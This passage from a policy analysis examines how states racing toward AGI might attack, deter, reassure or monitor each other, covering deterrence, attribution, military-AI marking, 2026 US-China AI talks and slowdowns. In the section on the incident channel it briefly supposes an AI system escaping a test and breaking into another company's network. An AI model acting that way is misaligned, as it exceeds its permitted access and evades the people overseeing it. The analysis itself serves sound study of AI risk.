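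The reviewer also doubts that the strategy would be as cheap as RAND suggests, since it calls for new agencies, duplicate infrastructure and better defences. The reviewer is anonymous, so we can judge these objections only by their reasoning, but governments do often underestimate the cost of new defence programmes.

### When protection looks like preparation to win

Washington may strengthen its defences as a precaution, but Beijing may see this as the last step before a bid for dominance. A country that meant to use AGI against its rivals would also want to guard its laboratories, hide its best models and prepare its power grid for retaliation. As Mueller points out, a state cannot make itself as safe as possible and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rival.

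The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defences. They limited these defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, partly because a country might feel safe enough to strike first if it could shoot down the missiles its enemy had left.

In the worked example, protection could backfire. The alarmed leaders did not attack when defences meant that an attack would remove only 30 per cent of the danger. But if the same defences convinced them that the rival was about to win, they might raise three of their estimates to 95 per cent each: that AGI is near, that the rival will be first and that its AGI will be decisive. An attack would then be worth about 26 to them, and they would attack.

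A rival might also attack while the defences are still unfinished. Israel bombed Osirak when it did partly because it expected the reactor to be fuelled soon, and bombing a fuelled reactor could have spread radioactive material. If Chinese leaders learned that the most important American laboratories would move underground in two years, they could face a similar deadline.

Some protective measures, such as repairing the software that runs hospitals and power stations, carry less of this risk. Mueller thinks that most measures to protect an AI industry provide little offensive power. Secrecy makes rivals harder to reassure because it hides progress as well as weaknesses. A government could reduce suspicion by letting outsiders test what its models can do while still guarding the models closely.

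### Making an attack costlier

Governments can also threaten to punish an attacker. Most attacks on AI would use hackers, agents or missiles, which put few of the attacker's troops at risk, so the punishment has to fall on the attacking state itself. Mueller doubts that threatening to destroy the attacker's AI industry in return would be enough to deter it. A state that was losing the race might accept that exchange because its rival would lose more.

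Nuclear weapons probably do much to deter a large attack, but a minor act of sabotage would not bring a nuclear response, and neither side knows exactly how far it could go before one became likely. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest conflicts to deter, and smaller attacks to be harder to deter because they seem less risky and seem to require fewer resources. Preventing small conflicts also matters because they can escalate.

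Threats of limited punishment have to be more believable than nuclear threats, because a small chance of limited punishment is less frightening to a potential attacker. Leaders can make their threats more believable by committing to them in public, so that backing down would be embarrassing. They can also define exactly what would trigger retaliation, but the rival then knows how far it can safely go. They could also build data centres near cities, so that an attack would seem more likely to escalate, but this would endanger nearby residents if deterrence failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building them away from cities.

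None of these threats works if the attacker expects to escape blame. A hacker or a bribed employee might disrupt a training run without leaving proof of who was responsible, though nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously. If the alarmed leaders expected retaliation to bring a loss of 60, but thought there was only a one in four chance that the victim would identify them, their expected loss would be 15, so sabotage worth 31 to them would still look attractive. If the chance rose to three in four, the expected loss would be 45, and they would hold back.

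Mueller considers better attribution clearly desirable because it threatens only states that attack and could stop a government from retaliating against the wrong country. He adds that attacks small enough to deny may also do less damage, which makes them less appealing. A government that knows who was responsible may still struggle to prove it to others. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hacking of Sony Pictures, some security experts doubted the accusation, partly because the government kept some of its evidence secret.

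### Making a rival less afraid

Mueller's third approach is to reduce the rival's reasons for attacking. If Beijing welcomed American leadership in AI, he writes, the United States would not need to fear a Chinese attack. He admits this is ambitious and thinks reassurance may work better with other countries. Washington could still encourage American and Chinese companies to work together, make its own AI projects more open, or share control of AI with its allies. Even a group that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little if the allies could restrain the United States.

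The commitment problem limits all of these measures, because a state can withdraw a reward or break a promise once it is stronger. Mueller therefore favours benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. For example, China might receive access to advanced AI services each year as long as nobody sabotaged American laboratories. But this access would make China stronger, and Washington could cut it off after reaching AGI. Reassurance also takes time, because suspicious foreigners notice the actions that confirm their fears and give actions more weight than words.

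Mueller also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces when its rival is already nervous. The government would give up little by following this advice, but it has limited control over the message because AI companies attract investors by promising extraordinary results.

Mazarr proposes a more formal kind of reassurance, in which the United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI projects. He doesn't expect the promise to be enough, since the two governments trust each other too little, but it could be a starting point for other agreements. India and Pakistan made a similar promise about their nuclear installations in 1988, after years of Pakistani fear that India would bomb Pakistan's nuclear plants, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the installations every January. They fought a war in 1999 and exchanged missile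 strikes in 2025, but no attack on a listed site has been confirmed.

India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities is encouraging, but it is unclear whether the promise prevented an attack, since both countries also had nuclear weapons by 1998. A similar promise would be harder to write for AI. Two governments could list their largest data centres, but they would probably disagree about whether a copied model, a cloud company or a power station counted as part of an AI project. Spying and hacking are also so common that a rule against all interference would fail at once. A narrower promise not to damage data centres or alter each other's models would be easier to keep.

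Mazarr calls his whole strategy "Resilient Equilibrium". Besides the promise, the United States would gather more intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand cyberattacks, engineered diseases and other harm from AI. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace, because it threatens to strike first rather than to retaliate.

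Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so neither country would gain complete dominance at any single moment. On that view, the greatest dangers would come one after another, such as a criminal using AI to design a pathogen, and resilience would help more than threats. The evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic makes a gradual transition less certain, though it does not show that a sudden leap is coming. Mazarr's strategy would be weakest after such a leap, when a broken promise could do the most harm. Continued American investment could also make the promise harder to believe, because it would look to Beijing much like a race.

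### Making military AI easier to recognise

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, consider how to reduce the uncertainty that makes rivals suspicious. They argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart and both armies and businesses use them widely. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's armed forces, but inspectors who examined its AI closely enough to catch cheating could learn its military weaknesses and its companies' secrets.

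Governments could instead make military AI look different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe point out that space rockets and long-range missiles had similar launch sites in the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union later put their missiles in underground silos to protect them, while civilian rockets stayed above ground and were designed to carry heavier loads. This made the two easier to tell apart, although neither government had intended it.

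Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to form a "cartel" to create such differences deliberately. Members might put hidden digital marks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, or require them to explain their decisions in ways people can check. Auditors would look for violations, and countries outside the cartel would have to follow the rules to buy advanced military AI. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and excluded India from much of this trade until 2008.

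They expect companies to cooperate out of self-interest. Governments buy a great deal of AI and can refuse to buy from companies that ignore the rules. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they could have lost an estimated $600 million a year if the United States had stayed out.

A cartel, or agreement between rivals, to separate and mark military computing hardware would probably help most in a crisis. If Chinese commanders could tell which American data centres were helping to aim missiles, they would have less reason to attack those serving ordinary businesses. But the rules would not reveal how close either country was to AGI, and the lack of a mark would not prove that a system was civilian. Separating military hardware would also make it easier for an enemy to target.

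Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposed cartel would work only if being first to AGI doesn't let a state eliminate its rivals, cheating brings only a small advantage, and nobody can keep that advantage secret for long. The cartel would therefore suit governments that doubt AGI will be decisive, which are already the least likely to attack. Vaynman and Volpe also expect companies to make major advances public. That assumption is less safe because Anthropic's unreleased models show that outsiders can miss an important change.

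### Policies for more than one future

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, offer a way to choose policies when nobody knows which assumptions are right. They ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence or level off for a long time? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or does it mainly want to use and copy it? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

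Officials would choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. They would then check whether the policy would also work in the most dangerous worlds and whether they could reverse it. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the answers were changing.

With this method, a president's advisers would have to state the beliefs that could lead to an attack. An adviser who wanted to strike Chinese data centres would have to argue that superintelligence was possible, that copying it was hard and that China was racing. If copying were easy, an attack would cause a shorter delay, because China could recover by stealing or imitating others' work. Protecting hospitals and power stations, improving attribution and keeping a line open to Beijing would be useful in all eight worlds.

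Sullivan and Feldman define success partly as keeping American military, economic and technological advantages over China, and they do not present their method mainly as a way to prevent war. A policy could therefore pass their test and still frighten Beijing. In the scenario where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they expect that an American lead would force Washington to decide whether to stop others from catching up. Burdette and Demelash think the temptation to stop them is the one most likely to lead to an attack.

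They also want the government to have a plan ready for each world. The plan for the most dangerous world could include sabotage, and if it leaked, Beijing might believe that Washington had already decided on sabotage.

Other RAND work looks for policies that suit several futures. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six kinds of strategy and identify "no-regret" steps that could form the basis of any of them. A July 2026 RAND paper argues that countries better able to cope with AI accidents may gain an advantage over their competitors. If so, governments would have a reason to invest in resilience even if they doubted that a rival would attack.

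### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. American and Chinese officials discussed AI partly as a trade issue, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the first two meetings. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed AI during economic consultations before the Washington summit. It called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive", and diplomats often use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed.

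The main agreement on AI incidents came from the Washington meeting. On 25 September the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about serious incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump's government prefers. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

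In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the United States and China to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, and he warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

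Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. But it is unclear whether the dialogue itself met by November, as planned. Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) mention neither a separate session nor a working incident channel.

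The Shenzhen agreement covers more than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which affirmed that a person must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement could reduce the danger Brundage worries about, that automated systems would start a "flash war". It would not stop leaders from deliberately attacking a laboratory, and outsiders could hardly check whether a person had approved a particular strike.

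The incident channel deals more directly with accidents that look like sabotage. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Similarly, if an American AI system escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's network, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese officials decided they were under attack.

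The warning would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered sabotage would also call the intrusion an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese officials initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion is deliberate. They also think an innocent government could provide convincing records 60 per cent of the time, while a guilty one could forge them 10 per cent of the time. If Washington provided such records, the officials should lower their estimate to about 4 per cent. If it could not, they should raise it to 36 per cent. The two governments should therefore agree in advance what records to keep and share.

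A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders might also ignore a warning about AI if they thought that talking would make them look weak or reveal too much.

The channel and the dialogue could therefore prevent a mistaken attack, but they do little when a government correctly believes its rival is ahead and fears what the rival will do. Researchers at RAND think at least some cooperation would leave both countries better placed to avoid bad outcomes, but that it will require deliberate diplomacy. The presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

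### Would a slowdown calm a rival?

Calls to slow development of the most advanced AI grew louder in 2026. Their supporters mostly want more time to make AI safe, but a slowdown could also affect the risk of attack by making AGI seem less near. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The effect of a slowdown depends on who slows down. The table uses the earlier example of Washington and Beijing under American export controls. In that example, both governments expect AGI to be decisive, and an attack would halve the danger but bring an expected loss of 20. If only American laboratories slow down, Washington's estimate of the chance that China reaches AGI first rises from 40 to 70 per cent, while Beijing's estimate of the chance that America does falls from 80 to 50 per cent. If both countries slow down, those estimates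 stay at 40 and 80 per cent, but both governments lower the probability they give to AGI being near from 90 to 50 per cent.

| Who slows down | Loss Washington avoids by attacking | Loss Beijing avoids by attacking | Who attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 31 | Beijing |
| Only the United States | 27 | 19 | Washington |
| Both | 9 | 17 | Neither |

These numbers are illustrative, and Beijing's decision in the second row is very close. In this example, an American slowdown could calm China but alarm the United States, while a joint slowdown could calm both.

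A slowdown by one country would also give its rival a chance to catch up, so American leaders would come under pressure to end a pause if China was closing the gap. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could most comfortably restrain itself if breakthroughs were hard to copy and China was not racing. They think a joint agreement would be most valuable, but more difficult, if both countries were racing towards superintelligence. They expect such an agreement to be fragile, because each side would distrust the other and could gain by cheating. They think it would be more workable if breakthroughs were easy to copy, since both governments would fear that terrorists or hostile states would soon have them too.

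A slowdown also has to be visible to reassure anyone. If an American company stopped releasing new models, Chinese intelligence might conclude that the company was hiding them. The two governments would have to let outsiders check large training runs, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection that inspectors could learn too much would apply again.

A joint pause can last for years, but one side can use it to prepare in secret, as happened with nuclear testing. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union began a large series of secretly prepared tests on 1 September 1961. Kennedy did not attack the Soviet programme, but he ordered American tests to resume within weeks.

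In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could usually detect violations. It allowed underground tests because the three governments could not agree on inspections. A slowdown in AI might have to start similarly, with limits on the largest training runs, which outsiders have some chance of noticing because they use so many chips and so much electricity. These limits would not cover progress from better software.
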